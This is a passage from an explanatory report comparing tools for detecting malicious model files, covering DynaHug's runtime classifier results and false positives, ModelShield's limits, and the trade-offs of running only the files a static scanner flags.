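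For text generation, DynaHug caught 2,011 of 2,025 malicious models and wrongly flagged one of 2,025 harmless ones, for an F1 score of 0.9963. It caught only 1,686 when the classifier was given whether each system call had occurred but not how many times. However, the researchers made all but 25 of the malicious models by adding malicious code to harmless ones, so the test provides little evidence of how DynaHug would handle the variety of real attacks.

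Ali and Case got a very different result when they ran DynaHug on the PickleBall files. It flagged all 336, including the 252 harmless ones. They had applied DynaHug's text-generation classifier to models built for many other tasks, which its developers didn't intend. But DynaHug also flagged a harmless PyTorch model in another of their tests. Nambiar and colleagues note that recordings vary with the test machine's software and hardware, so a classifier trained on one machine may flag everything on another as unusual. An organization would probably have to train its own classifier and retrain it after each major update.

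DynaHug also can't observe anything that happens after loading. It could load nine of ModelShield's 41 malicious models, and Ali and Case count only five of those as attacks it could have observed.

### Running the files that a scanner flags

Static and runtime tools make different mistakes, so an organization could use a fast static scan to choose which models to run. In the sample of 10,000 files, ModelShield could run the 565 flagged ones in less than three hours, compared with about two days for the whole sample. It would confirm five attacks and detect no harm in the other 560 files.

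The organization couldn't safely approve those 560 files, because three of them are malicious. An alarm from ModelShield is strong evidence against a file, but a run without one only lowers the chance that a flagged file is malicious from 1.4% to about 0.5%. For each of the 560, someone would still have to read the lifted code, look for a safetensors copy or do without the model.
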